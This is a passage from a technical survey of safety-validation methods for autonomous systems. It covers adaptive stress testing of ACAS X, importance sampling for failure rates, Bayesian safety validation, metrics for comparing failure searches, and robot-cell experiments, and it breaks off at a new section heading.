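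Suppose a pedestrian makes three choices while a car approaches a crossing. In path A the pedestrian sets off early, walks fast and doesn't look. In path B the pedestrian waits, crosses normally and then suddenly runs back in front of the car. Both paths end in a collision. In path C the car misses the pedestrian by 2 metres.

| Path | Probability | Sum of logs | Total if R_E = 0 | Total if R_E = 100 |
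|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, collision | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03 | −3.5 | −3.5 | 96.5 |
| B, collision | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.000048 | −9.9 | −9.9 | 90.1 |
| C, near miss | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 | −0.7 | −2.7 | −2.7 |

A search rewarded only for collisions would score A and B equally, although A is 625 times as likely. The last two columns show that if R_E is 0, the harmless path C outranks both collisions because its steps are so likely.

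Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, get the same effect by giving a failure a reward of 0 and subtracting a large constant from the reward for any run without one. Their printed formula also subtracts an action term, which two of their three examples set to the log-probability. Taken literally, this rewards rare actions, so the log-probability should be added instead.

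One argument for finding the most likely failure path is that no other failure path can be more likely. This is true if the search has not stopped at a local optimum, but it does not limit the total probability of failure. If the most likely failure path has a probability of one in a million, and a million others each have a probability of one in a billion, the system fails about once in a thousand runs.

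### The ACAS X study

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry. Both systems track nearby aircraft and tell pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, usually 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. Lee and colleagues searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the chance of such an event being an actual collision is below one in ten.

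Because the prototype's internal state was hidden, the search controlled the simulator only through the seeds of its random number generator. At each one-second step, the search chose a seed, which the simulator used to draw the pilots' next commands for acceleration, vertical speed and turning. The simulator then returned the probability of that draw, the miss distance and whether a near collision had occurred. The search picked new seeds uniformly at random, so new commands came up as often as they do in the traffic model, and it was guided only in which earlier seeds it returned to.

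For two aircraft, the traffic model came from radar records of US airspace. With three, the aircraft started on a circle and flew towards its centre. The sensors had no noise. The pilots followed every instruction exactly, with a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for any later one.

| Experiment | Starting situations | Runs for each | Situations with a near collision |
|---|---|---|---|
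| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | 18 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 22 |

In simulations with two aircraft, several near collisions happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude during a pilot's five-second delay, which left the aircraft told to climb below the other one. Other cases needed a very fast turn, or a pilot who first flew against the instruction. Most had several causes, and Lee and colleagues judged many of them extremely rare in practice.

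The search with three aircraft produced a more useful finding. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each aircraft sends the other a message about which direction to avoid. In some encounters all three received conflicting messages, and the system then gave them all the same vertical speed to follow, so they closed in without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of this weakness, and both the TCAS and ACAS X teams were working on it.

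Lee and colleagues also compared tree search with plain Monte Carlo simulation on the two-aircraft encounters. They gave both methods the same computing time on a laptop rather than the same number of runs, so the comparison accounts for the extra calculations tree search needs. Tree search found more near collisions as the time increased, while Monte Carlo found none at any of the time limits they tried.

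The differential version runs two simulators in parallel, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, from the same starting state and with the same seeds. The reward increases by R_E if ACAS X fails and decreases by R_E if TCAS fails. If neither fails, the reward is higher when the miss distance is small with ACAS X and large with TCAS. As before, the reward also includes the log-probabilities, now from both runs. This method is useful for testing a new release because it searches for situations that the old version handled and the new one does not.

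The differential search found that ACAS X waits longer than TCAS before alerting, which avoids unnecessary alarms but sometimes leaves too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. When the roles of the two systems were reversed, the search found cases in which TCAS changed its instruction after the aircraft had crossed in altitude, so following the new instruction brought them back together.

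Lee and colleagues kept the ten best runs from each start and counted 28 near collisions for ACAS X and 39 for TCAS, or 39% more. Runs from the same start probably resemble each other, so it is more reliable to compare the number of starts that led to a near collision, which was 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. Both counts favour ACAS X, as do large random simulations, but the difference was smaller in the random simulations, where TCAS had 20% more near collisions over 75 million encounters.

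The score uses the straight-line distance between the aircraft as the miss distance, which does not quite match the rule for a near collision. Two aircraft 400 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet vertically are in a near collision at a distance of 410 feet. If one is 120 feet directly above the other, they are closer together but not in a near collision. R_E corrects the ranking once the search has found a failure, but until then the search can favour the wrong runs. A margin computed from the rule itself would avoid this.

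### The share of failures is not a failure rate

The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. This share is not an estimate of how often such encounters end in near collisions, because the search tries 2,000 continuations of each encounter and keeps the worst. The share also rises with computing time, which has no effect on how dangerous the aircraft are. In nearly six million random encounters from the same traffic model, a later version of ACAS X had near collisions in 0.017%, about a thousandth of the search's figure.

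In tests of a driverless truck, the share of runs that ended in a collision depended heavily on the search method. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial truck's planning software while another vehicle cut in ahead of it. The tester added errors to the truck's perceived position of that vehicle. With the same software, scenario and noise model, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs after training and a second method in about 3%, while 2,000 plain random runs produced none. Only the random runs measure how often collisions occur under that noise model, and by the 3/n rule the rate is at most 0.15%.

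*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises driving studies that publish failure rates without statistical evidence that they reflect real-world outcomes. The number of failures found by a guided search can measure how well the search works, but a safety case should not present it as a failure rate.

### Recovering the rate by weighting

A tester can still estimate the rate from guided runs if each run comes from a known distribution. Importance sampling draws runs from a distribution q that favours danger, then corrects for this with weights. If run i has probability p(i) in real operation and q(i) in the search, its weight is wᵢ = p(i)/q(i). The estimated failure rate from n runs is

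(1/n) × Σ wᵢfᵢ

where fᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 if it did not.

Suppose a robot fails in 1 of every 10,000 runs, and q makes every failure 1,000 times as frequent. One run in ten now fails, so 1,000 runs give about 100 failures. Each failure has a weight of 1/1,000, so the weights add up to about 0.1. Dividing by the 1,000 runs gives about 0.0001, the true rate.

With 100 failures, the typical error is about 10%. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), plain random sampling needs about 10^(r+2) runs to estimate a probability of 10^−r that precisely, or a million in this example. Importance sampling needs 99.9% fewer runs here, but only because every failure has the same weight.

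In practice the weights vary, especially in long runs. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer calculate the weight of a run by multiplying the ratios p/q of all its steps (*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, 2024). If each of 50 disturbances is 10% less likely under q than under p, the run gets a weight of (1/0.9)⁵⁰, or about 194. A few such runs can dominate the estimate.

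The tester must also decide on importance sampling before the search begins. It is hard to work out the probability, q, that an evolutionary or tree search gave to any particular run. Without q, the weights cannot be calculated, so the log of an ordinary guided search cannot be turned into a failure rate afterwards. A search can still help by showing where the failures are. In *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) use an adversarial learner to find failures and inform the sampling distribution.

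### What spoils the estimate

The estimate is correct on average only if q can sample every failure that could occur in operation. Suppose the rate of 1 in 10,000 comes from two hazards, with hazard A causing 6 failures in every 100,000 runs and hazard B causing 4. If q never samples failures from hazard B, the estimate settles at 6 in 100,000, which is 40% too low. More runs make the estimate look more precise but don't correct this error.

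It is hardly better if q reaches hazard B very rarely, because the estimate is then right on average over all searches but wrong in almost every one. Suppose q reaches hazard B once in 100,000 runs, which gives those failures a weight of 4. About 99% of searches with 1,000 runs will miss hazard B and give an estimate near 0.00006. The other 1% will hit it, which adds 4/1,000 to the estimate and brings it to about 0.004, 40 times the true rate.

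*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to the outputs of language models, calls this problem "under-coverage". *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found an example with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits q to the most dangerous runs so far. In one driving scenario, the method drew too few failures from two groups at the edges and far too many from a rare group in the middle. The researchers could see this only because they also had failures from plain Monte Carlo runs to compare against.

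Repeating the estimate with new seeds shows how much it varies, and *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) does this 20 times. However, all 20 estimates can agree because they all miss the same hazard. A simple precaution is to draw a tenth of the runs from the real distribution p. The overall sampling distribution q is then at least a tenth of p everywhere, so no weight p/q can exceed 10 and any failure possible under p can be sampled, although a hazard that random search would rarely hit is still hard to find.

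An error in the probability model distorts the estimated failure rate just as much, and taking more samples does not reveal it. Suppose a robot fails whenever its sensor is wrong by more than 4 metres, and the sensor errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero. If their standard deviation is 1 metre, the robot fails about 6 times in 100,000. If it is actually 1.25 metres, the robot fails about 137 times in 100,000, or 22 times as often. The rate of rare failures depends on the extremes of the distribution, where there is the least data to check the model.

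Researchers also tend to model disturbances at different times as independent. If they were independent, a sensor error that stayed at least two standard deviations to one side for 20 steps would have a probability of about 10⁻³³, but a miscalibrated sensor may produce such an error all day. Katz and colleagues note that errors in the bearing of other aircraft persist over time.

Warner and colleagues treated their noise model as a specification of the worst errors a sensor may make, which avoided the need to measure the truck's sensors. If the sensors meet this specification, the truck should be at least as safe as it was in simulation. This is sensible for a supplier contract, but the specification would have to limit persistent errors as well as large ones.

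In the ACAS X study, Lee and colleagues concluded that some failures are even rarer than their model predicts. The real system warns pilots about nearby traffic before it gives any instruction, which should discourage sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft, but the simulated pilots received no such warnings.

### Bayesian safety validation

If each simulation is slow and only a few inputs vary, a surrogate model can do most of the sampling. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, fit a Gaussian process to the runs so far. It predicts the probability of failure for every input and needs only pass-or-fail results. Each round adds three runs, chosen by different rules:

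1. **Exploration** picks the input where the surrogate is least certain.
2. **Boundary refinement** picks a point near the predicted border between passing and failing.
3. **Failure sampling** draws a point from the region predicted to fail, in proportion to its probability in operation.

The first two rules favour likely inputs early on and gradually give more weight to unlikely ones. For deterministic systems, the method then covers the input space with a fine grid and uses the surrogate, not the simulator, to predict which grid points fail. The estimated failure rate is the total operational probability of those points divided by the total for all grid points.

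Moss and colleagues tested the rules on a problem with two square failure regions and a known failure rate, using 90 runs and five seeds for each combination.

| Rules used | Runs that failed | Error in the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Boundary refinement only | 41.1% | 93.7% |
| Failure sampling only | 70.7% | 21.7% |
| Boundary refinement and failure sampling | 43.6% | 24.8% |
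| All three | 29.8% | 3.6% |

Failure sampling alone found the most failures, but its error was six times that of the full method, which combines all three components. Exploration alone found the fewest failures but was almost as accurate as the full method. For estimating a failure rate, learning where the system does not fail is as important as collecting failures.

They then applied the method to a neural network that looks for the runway in camera images during an automatic landing. The inputs were the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, and a failure was an image in which the network missed the runway. Of 999 simulated images, 571 (57.2%) were failures. The estimated failure rate in operation was much lower, at 0.58%, because most of the failures lay at angles and distances that rarely occur. Plain random sampling would have produced about six failures from the same number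 of images.

The true failure rate for the runway detector is unknown, so there is no way to check the estimate's error. The estimate relies on the surrogate's predictions and would miss a small failure region between the simulated points. The grid also limits the method to a few inputs. At 500 values per input, it has 250,000 points for two inputs but would have about 10¹⁶ for six. Moss and colleagues stress that the result depends largely on the model of how often each angle and distance occurs.

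### Methods for longer runs and rarer failures

Delecki and colleagues designed their method for systems that run for many steps. A neural network looks at the current state and sets the distribution of the next disturbance, so q can push a pendulum to the left when it leans left and to the right when it leans right. The method repeats three steps:

1. Simulate a batch of runs with the current network and record their weights.
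2. Compare each new run with a stored one, and usually keep whichever better represents likely failures.
3. Retrain the network on the stored runs.

The final estimate uses all the recorded weights. The training objective penalises a network that gives little probability to any known group of failures. This reduces under-coverage, but it cannot help with a group that no run has reached. On four simulated systems, the estimates were more accurate than those of plain Monte Carlo and earlier importance-sampling methods.

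Diffusion models, the type of network used in many image generators, can learn more complicated sets of failures. In the truck study, Warner and colleagues started with 500 random sequences of sensor errors and kept the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together. They then trained a diffusion model on those sequences, drew new ones from it and repeated the process. This method caused collisions in about 3% of runs.

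It found fewer collisions than adaptive stress testing, but they were far more plausible. Their average log-probability was −1,491, compared with −2,870 for adaptive stress testing, which had settled on a single pattern of errors. This is surprising, since adaptive stress testing is meant to find the most likely failure, but the penalty for runs without a collision may explain it. When Warner and colleagues raised the penalty from 500 to 10,000 during tuning, the share of collisions rose from 45% to 96%, but the average log-probability fell from −2,465 to −5,360. With a penalty of 10,000, raising the chance of a collision from 90% to 96% reduces the expected penalty by 600 points, so the learner gains by using very unlikely errors to ensure a crash. A tester who wants likely failures should therefore make the penalty only as large as necessary.

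Even a likely collision may not be the software's fault. Avoiding four of the nine collisions from the diffusion model would have required the truck to brake harder than it physically could. The other five were failures of the planner.

Subset simulation reaches rare failures in stages defined by the risk score. For example, a car might come within 8 metres of a pedestrian in 10% of random runs. The method varies those runs slightly to produce more that come within 8 metres, and 10% of these come within 4 metres. Of those, 10% come within 1 metre, and of those, 10% end in a collision. The failure rate is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 runs at each stage, this takes 4,000 runs, while plain sampling needs a million to estimate the rate with 10% error, although the stages add further errors. Engineers interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use similar techniques, but named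 scenarios with many varying inputs as the main limitation. A misleading score is also a problem here, because the first stage may discard failures that don't begin with a close approach.

For whole vehicles, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent testers estimate a crash rate before a large-scale launch. The tester builds simulated traffic from recorded driving, makes the other vehicles perform dangerous manoeuvres more often, and weights the crash count to correct for this. A separate test covers basic skills, such as following another car, in fixed scenarios. Because the simulated traffic responds to the car being tested, the crash-rate test can also expose cars that put themselves in danger, for instance by lingering in another driver's blind spot.

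All these methods change how often each disturbance occurs. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) instead keeps the original distribution and trains a fast classifier to predict which runs will fail. The classifier can process millions of cases, and a smaller number of full simulations then corrects its average error. A poor classifier, such as one that misses a group of failures, makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. However, the correction can reflect the missed failures only if the full simulations include some of them.

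## Measuring which search method is better

Two studies of the same valet-parking scenario ranked random search differently. The first used a grid in which each cell stood for a certain distance and speed at the moment of danger. Sorokin's guided search filled 93 cells, and random search filled 28. The second, *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024), found that random search covered the dangerous inputs better than three guided algorithms. The studies used different algorithms, and the first counted different outcomes while the second looked at the conditions that led to them.

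The table lists the measures that such studies use and the main weakness of each.

| Measure | Definition | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Share of searches that find no failure within the budget | Ignores everything after the first failure |
| Runs to the first failure | Number of runs up to the first unsafe one | Has no value for a search that finds nothing |
| Number of unsafe behaviours | Number of runs that broke the safety rule | Counts near-copies of one failure as many |
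| Mean risk score | Average score of the unsafe runs | Falls when a search finds extra, milder failures |
| Distinct failure types | Number of groups of similar failures | Depends on how the tester forms the groups |
| Coverage of the failure region | How close the failures found lie to all the failing inputs | Requires knowing nearly all the failing inputs |
| Computing time | Time for simulating, choosing runs and any training | Depends on the hardware and the simulator |

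### Why counting failures favours repetition

A guided search tests scenarios similar to those that have already scored well. If a worker walking at 1.50 metres per second collides with the robot, the search will soon try 1.49 and 1.51. If those also cause collisions, the search has found three unsafe behaviours, but the engineers have only one flaw to fix. Random search rarely tests such similar scenarios, so its count of unsafe behaviours grows more slowly even when it finds as many flaws.

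*DreamTest* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. Its method trains a neural network to predict how a simulation will unfold, then uses the predictions to choose which 50 simulations to run. On a simulated car that steers by camera, a genetic algorithm guided by the network found an average of 36.8 failures per search. Of these, 33.0 were exact copies of failures from the training log, which the algorithm had used as starting points. The other 3.8 fell into an average of 1.1 groups of similar crashes. A simpler procedure ranked 3,000 fresh candidates by predicted risk and simulated the top 50. It found 12.2 new failures in 4.8 groups, even though its raw count was only a third of the genetic algorithm's.

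Removing exact copies isn't enough, because a tiny change to the input makes a failure count as new. *Dynasto* (2026), which tests driving software against a hostile car on a simulated motorway, first removes near-duplicates using a similarity threshold calibrated on about 100 hand-picked scenarios. It then describes each remaining failure as a series of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, and groups similar series. This reduced about 200 failures to about 12 patterns for each of the two driving systems.

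Grouping failures also changed which method appeared better. *Dynasto* chose the starting positions and speeds either with a genetic algorithm or at random. On one driving system, the genetic algorithm found 31% more failures. Across both systems, it found only about 10% more patterns, a difference that was not statistically significant. The mobile-robot learners likewise found many more collisions than random search but hardly any more types of collision.

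The mean risk score can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose one search finds a single failure that scores 4, while another finds the same failure and nine more that score 2.2 each. The second search has a mean of about 2.4, compared with 4 for the first, even though it found more failures. The highest score found is a better measure of severity because extra discoveries cannot lower it.

### Counting types of failure

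Counting groups requires deciding how similar two failures must be to belong together, because coarse groups merge different flaws and fine ones split a single flaw into several. *DreamTest* repeats its count with every number of groups from 2 to 40, using the same groups for all methods. With the camera-steered car and the ranking procedure, several rival methods covered more groups than *DreamTest* when the groups were coarse, but *DreamTest* covered the most when they were fine. A tester who reported only one number of groups could therefore have picked one that favoured a particular method.

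Some studies also measure how evenly the failures are spread over the groups. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) uses entropy for this. If 100 failures fall into four groups of 25, the entropy is 2 bits. If the groups contain 97, 1, 1 and 1, it is 0.24 bits. The two results are equally good for finding hazards, since both include all four types, but the low entropy is a warning that another search might miss the three rare ones.

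Another common measure is the average distance between all pairs of failures. Suppose one method finds five failures in which a pedestrian waits 1 second and five in which the pedestrian waits 5 seconds. The average distance between pairs is 2.2 seconds. If another method finds ten failures with waits spread evenly from 1 to 5 seconds, the average is 1.6 seconds. Two tight clusters therefore score higher than an even spread.

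*Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) used this measure and found that a genetic algorithm produced twice as many failures as random testing, and more varied ones. Sorokin and colleagues point out that Humeniuk and colleagues found the opposite on a lane-keeping system, using a different measure of similarity. Song and colleagues list other measures of variety used in driving studies, including counts of road types and comparisons of how often each action occurs. A claim that one method finds "more diverse" failures is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the measure used.

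### Covering the failure region

Sorokin and colleagues compared the failures each method found with an approximate map of all the failures there were. They divided the range of each input into equal intervals and simulated every combination. The combinations that failed form the reference set, Z. If A is the set of failures that a search found, its coverage inverted distance is

CID = (1/|Z|) × Σ d(z, A)

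where d(z, A) is the distance from the reference failure z to the nearest failure in A, and the sum runs over all z in Z. A lower value means better coverage.

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian who waits 1 to 2 seconds or 4 to 5 seconds, and the reference failures are at 1, 1.5, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5 seconds. One search finds twenty failures, all between 1 and 2 seconds, including the three reference points there. The distances from the reference points to the nearest failure found are 0, 0, 0, 2, 2.5 and 3, so the CID, their average, is 1.25. Another search finds two failures, at 1.5 and 4.5 seconds. Its distances are 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so its CID is 0.33. The second search covers the failure region much better, even though it finds a tenth as many failures.

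The valet-parking system behaved much like this example. Sorokin and colleagues repeated each 2,000-run search ten times. The guided methods were NSGA-II, a version of NSGA-II that also rewards distance from earlier tests, and OMOPSO, which moves a swarm of candidates through the search space. The results below use the loosest of three definitions of failure. The failure counts come from one search per method, and the CID values are averages over all ten.

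| Method | Failures in one search | Average CID |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 89 | 0.073 |
| OMOPSO | 57 | 0.106 |
| NSGA-II with a reward for distance | 137 | 0.153 |
| NSGA-II | 429 | 0.231 |

NSGA-II found nearly five times as many failures as random search but had the worst coverage, because its failures lay close together. Random search also had the best coverage on a second system, a handwritten-digit classifier, under all three definitions.

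Sorokin and colleagues argue that this happens because NSGA-II is designed to find the Pareto front. With two scores, the front is at most a curve, while the failures usually fill an area, which points on a curve cannot cover well. The argument is sound for a search that has settled on the front. It applies less directly to the experiment, which counted every failure found along the way. Even so, the search evidently spent most of its runs in a small part of the region.

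Random search had less of an advantage when failures were rare. Under the loosest definition of failure, 3.6% of the grid points failed. Under the strictest, 0.4% failed, the CID was 0.272 for random search and 0.438 for NSGA-II, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.08). This is unsurprising, since one random search found ten such failures and NSGA-II found 111. The study therefore does not show that random search covers failures better when a product is nearly finished and seldom fails.

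The guided methods also found a first failure sooner in most cases, but the size of their advantage is unclear. Under the loosest definition, the paper reports an average of 1.5 "iterations" for NSGA-II and 5 for random search. At a failure rate of 3.6%, random search should need about 28 runs on average. Five iterations would be 5 runs if an iteration is a single run, or 200 if it is a batch of 40, as in NSGA-II, and neither matches.

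Few testers could use CID on their own system. The reference set for three inputs took 15,625 runs, nearly eight times as many as a search was allowed, and a tester who had done those runs would not need the search. Sorokin and colleagues intend the measure for developing algorithms, on systems that are quick to simulate. CID also gives little weight to small regions. If 550 of 558 reference failures come from one flaw and 8 from another, missing the second flaw hardly changes the average. The number of separate regions reached should therefore be reported alongside the CID.

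If the tester has a probability model of the inputs, it also helps to measure density separately from coverage, as *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* does. Density is high when a method's failures match the most common real ones, while coverage measures how much of the full range they include. A method can have high density while missing every rare type of failure.

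### Including the time spent choosing runs

Comparing search methods over equal numbers of runs ignores the time they spend outside the simulator. In *DreamTest*, the ranking procedure took 25 to 30 minutes to choose and simulate 50 runs for the camera-steered car. A search that made small changes to known failures took 30 to 40 hours for the same number, mostly because it kept producing roads that the simulator could not build. Training the prediction network took about an hour, and the best results came from ten such networks.

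Training time can also look small if it is divided among several searches. *SimFusion* (2026) reports up to 31.4% fewer runs on a detailed simulator, with a predictor shared by six searches. Suppose a predictor takes as long to train as 600 runs. Divided among six searches, that is the equivalent of 100 runs each, but a tester who needs only one search must spend the time of all 600. The fairest figure is the total time needed to produce the list of failures, including training, with the number of runs given separately so that readers with slower simulators can work out their own totals.

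### Six robot cells with planted hazards

The experiment with the virtual factory worker avoids some of these problems because each test had a known flaw to find. Huck and colleagues built six simulated robot cells, each with one deliberate safety flaw. People who had not worked on the search method designed the cells, so that the flaws would not be too easy to find. Monte Carlo tree search and random search each ran ten times per cell, with different random seeds. Each run could try up to 320 sequences of eight actions, and a sequence ended early if it led to an unsafe state.

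The table gives the average number of runs to discovery, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Cell and planted flaw | Tree search | Random search | Misses (tree, random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence: the worker can reach the robot through a feed opening | 16.3 (12.8) | 37.4 (52.8) | 0, 0 |
| Safety mat: it covers the front of the cell but not the sides | 131.6 (76.6) | 203.4 (133.4) | 1, 4 |
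| Table: the slowed robot can still hit the worker's head too hard | 83.1 (45.8) | 115.8 (113.0) | 0, 1 |
| Light curtain: the arm sticks out and cannot stop in time | 14.9 (13.4) | 28.5 (23.4) | 0, 0 |
| Two robots: the worker enters one scanner zone and reaches for the other robot | 69.4 (66.8) | 174.3 (137.7) | 0, 2 |
| Heavy part: the speed limit ignores the weight the robot carries | 24.6 (25.6) | 71.1 (57.9) | 0, 0 |

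Tree search was faster on average in every cell. Random search missed the flaw in 7 of 60 searches, or 11.7%, and tree search in 1 of 60, or 1.7%. (For the fence cell, Huck's thesis prints 12.8 as the tree-search average, but in the original paper this is the standard deviation.)

The published results cover only the first unsafe state found in each search, so they show how quickly and reliably each method finds a first flaw, but not which method would have found a second.

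### The search that settled on the wrong side

Tree search's only miss was in the cell with the safety mat, where a worker could go round either end of the mat and reach in behind the fence. On the left, the worker could touch a fast-moving part of the arm, and the collision force exceeded the limit. On the right, the worker could reach only the area near the robot's base, which moves more slowly, so the collision was too weak to count as unsafe.

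Huck's replay of this search showed that it had settled on the right side. A run that ended far from the robot earned −100, while a contact at 80% of the force limit, for example, earned −1.25. Because reaching in from the right scored far better than most other runs, the search kept refining it and never found the dangerous collision on the left. The weak collision was a local optimum, and escaping it required walking round the other end of the mat.

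Random search missed the same flaw four times, but only because it never drew a suitable path. Each run had the same chance of success, so more runs would have steadily raised the chance of finding the flaw. A tree search that has settled on the wrong side may waste many extra runs there, so it is better to use them to start again with a new seed. The tree search found the flaw with nine of its ten seeds.

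### Recalculating the results

The following calculations are not in the original work and use only its printed figures. The averages above count each unsuccessful search as 320 runs, which makes random search look better than it was. Leaving out the unsuccessful searches would make it look even better, because that would remove its slowest searches.

A fairer figure is the total number of runs made before each search's first discovery, counting all 320 for a search that found nothing, divided by the number of successful searches. It estimates how many runs a tester needs to make a discovery when starting a new search after every 320 runs without success. In the mat cell, the figure is 339 for random search and 146 for tree search, which needed 1,316 runs for nine discoveries.

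| Cell | Average of successful searches (tree, random) | Runs per discovery (tree, random) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety mat | 111, 126 | 146, 339 |
| Table | 83, 93 | 83, 129 |
| Two robots | 69, 138 | 69, 218 |

Guidance reduced the number of runs in the mat cell by only 12% if only successful searches are counted, but by 57% if measured as runs per discovery, which includes the runs from failed searches. Most of the benefit came from guided search missing the flaw less often.

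Huck and colleagues call the average for tree search "significantly smaller in all scenarios" but report no statistical test. An approximate t-test on the printed averages and standard deviations gives a p-value below 0.05 in only two of the six cells, the one with two robots and the one with the heavy part. Neither result would remain significant after correcting for six tests. However, tree search had the smaller average in all six cells, and combining the tests gives a p-value well below 0.01. This is good evidence that tree search was faster across the cells as a group, but not that it was faster in each one.

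The evidence on missed hazards is weaker. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would divide the eight misses at least as unevenly as 7 to 1 about 6% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p ≈ 0.06), which is just above the usual 0.05 limit. The test treats all 60 searches with a method as alike, although all the misses came from three cells. If the true miss rates are 11.7% and 1.7%, a study would need roughly 100 to 120 searches per method for an 80% chance of a significant result, or about twenty seeds per cell instead of ten.

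### A protocol for a fair comparison

A tester can avoid most of these problems with a few decisions before the first run:

1. Choose one main measure that matches the purpose, such as runs per discovery for a quick check or distinct failure types for a thorough one.
2. Give every method the same budget, action set, starting states and safety rule. Include training and tuning in the cost.
3. Tune each method on systems that are not part of the comparison.
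4. Repeat every search with at least ten seeds, and more if misses are rare.
5. Group the failures from all methods together, with the same rule for everyone.
6. Publish the result of every search, including those that found nothing.

A researcher who tunes a new method on the test problems but leaves the rival at its default settings could give the new method a large advantage through tuning alone. *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (2022) reports that, on 34 of 39 test problems, changing a single setting altered the share of searches that found a failure. The change ranged from 2 to 62 percentage points and averaged 23.6.

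Publishing every search lets others check the result. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) repeated an earlier study of the decision-tree method that Sorokin used for comparison. Its values for how widely the best scenarios were spread differed markedly from those in the original study.

The number of runs to discovery is usually too skewed for a comparison of averages. A rank test, such as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test (also known as the Mann-Whitney test), avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the results. If all the searches had the same budget, those that found nothing can tie for last place, so there is no need to guess how long they would have taken.

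The test should come with an effect size, which says how large the difference is. Vargha and Delaney's A12 is the probability that a randomly chosen search with one method does better than a randomly chosen search with the other, counting ties as half. Suppose five guided searches find a hazard after 20, 35, 60 and 90 runs and not at all, while five random searches find it after 50, 110 and 200 runs and twice not at all. There are 25 possible pairs:

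- The guided searches with 20 and 35 runs beat all five random ones, which gives 10 points.
- Those with 60 and 90 runs beat four each, which gives 8 points.
- The unsuccessful guided search ties with two random ones, which gives 1 point.

A12 is 19/25 = 0.76, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Sorokin and colleagues call values above 0.71 large. But with only five searches per method, the rank test gives a p-value of about 0.2, which is too high to rule out chance. Cliff's delta, the effect size used in *Dynasto*, puts the same information on a scale from −1 to 1. It equals 2 × A12 − 1, or 0.52 here.

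If each search by one method shares something with a search by the other, such as a starting situation or training data, a paired test is more sensitive. *DreamTest* uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for this reason, with ten pairs per comparison.

The systems in the comparison should contain both planted and natural faults. With planted faults, the tester knows what they are and can count the ones each method misses, but they may be easier to find or simpler than real faults, an objection Meyer raised about ordinary software. At least some systems should contain two or more faults, including a mild one that could draw a search away from a severe one, as the right side of the mat did. With natural faults, nobody knows how many there are. The tester can pool the faults found by all the methods and calculate the share each method found, but the pool will not include faults that every method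 missed.

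## Deciding whether guidance is worth its cost

A tester with one system to check has no time to compare search methods over dozens of seeds, so they must judge in advance whether guided search is worth using. Random search tends to do as well or better when failures are common, when the risk score is misleading or noisy, or when the guided method keeps finding the same failures or takes too long to choose each run.

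### The gearbox station with and without a light curtain

The clearest evidence on common failures comes from the gearbox station in Huck's thesis, because he made the same job safer in small steps. He modelled the station on one in a German car plant. The worker fetches two bearings, puts one into the gearbox housing and presses a button. The robot then lowers a gearwheel into the housing while the worker fits the other bearing into the cover. In the first version, which has no safeguards, the gearwheel can crush a hand against the housing, and the robot's elbow can hit the worker's head. In the second version, a light curtain in front of the robot triggers a stop, but the stop comes too late.

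Huck gave tree search and random search 500 runs and ten seeds each, and counted the different action sequences that led to an unsafe state. Random search found more without the curtain, and tree search found more with it. He then varied the response time, starting with a curtain that never triggers a stop and shortening the delay step by step. Tree search found fewer sequences than random search at first, but it overtook random search and its advantage grew as the stop became faster.

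He suggests that tree search probably settles on certain sequences and repeats them at other walking speeds and hand positions. This raised the average risk score of the unsafe runs it found, but at the unprotected station it left fewer runs for new sequences than random search did.

The first station is small enough that random search tries about three-quarters of its 366 feasible sequences in 500 draws. If the 56 known unsafe sequences were unsafe at every speed and hand position, random search would find about 42 of them, leaving little for guidance to add. With the curtain at the second station, many sequences probably lead to a collision only at some speeds or positions. Repeating promising sequences, which hurt tree search at the first station, may therefore have helped it at the second. Huck did not directly test whether it did.

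Tree search chose only the sequence of actions, and both methods drew the speeds and positions at random. Huck also tried adding guidance by using an optimiser to choose these continuous values. The optimiser had to simulate each sequence several times and gave no significant advantage.

### A driving result that depended on how crashes were counted

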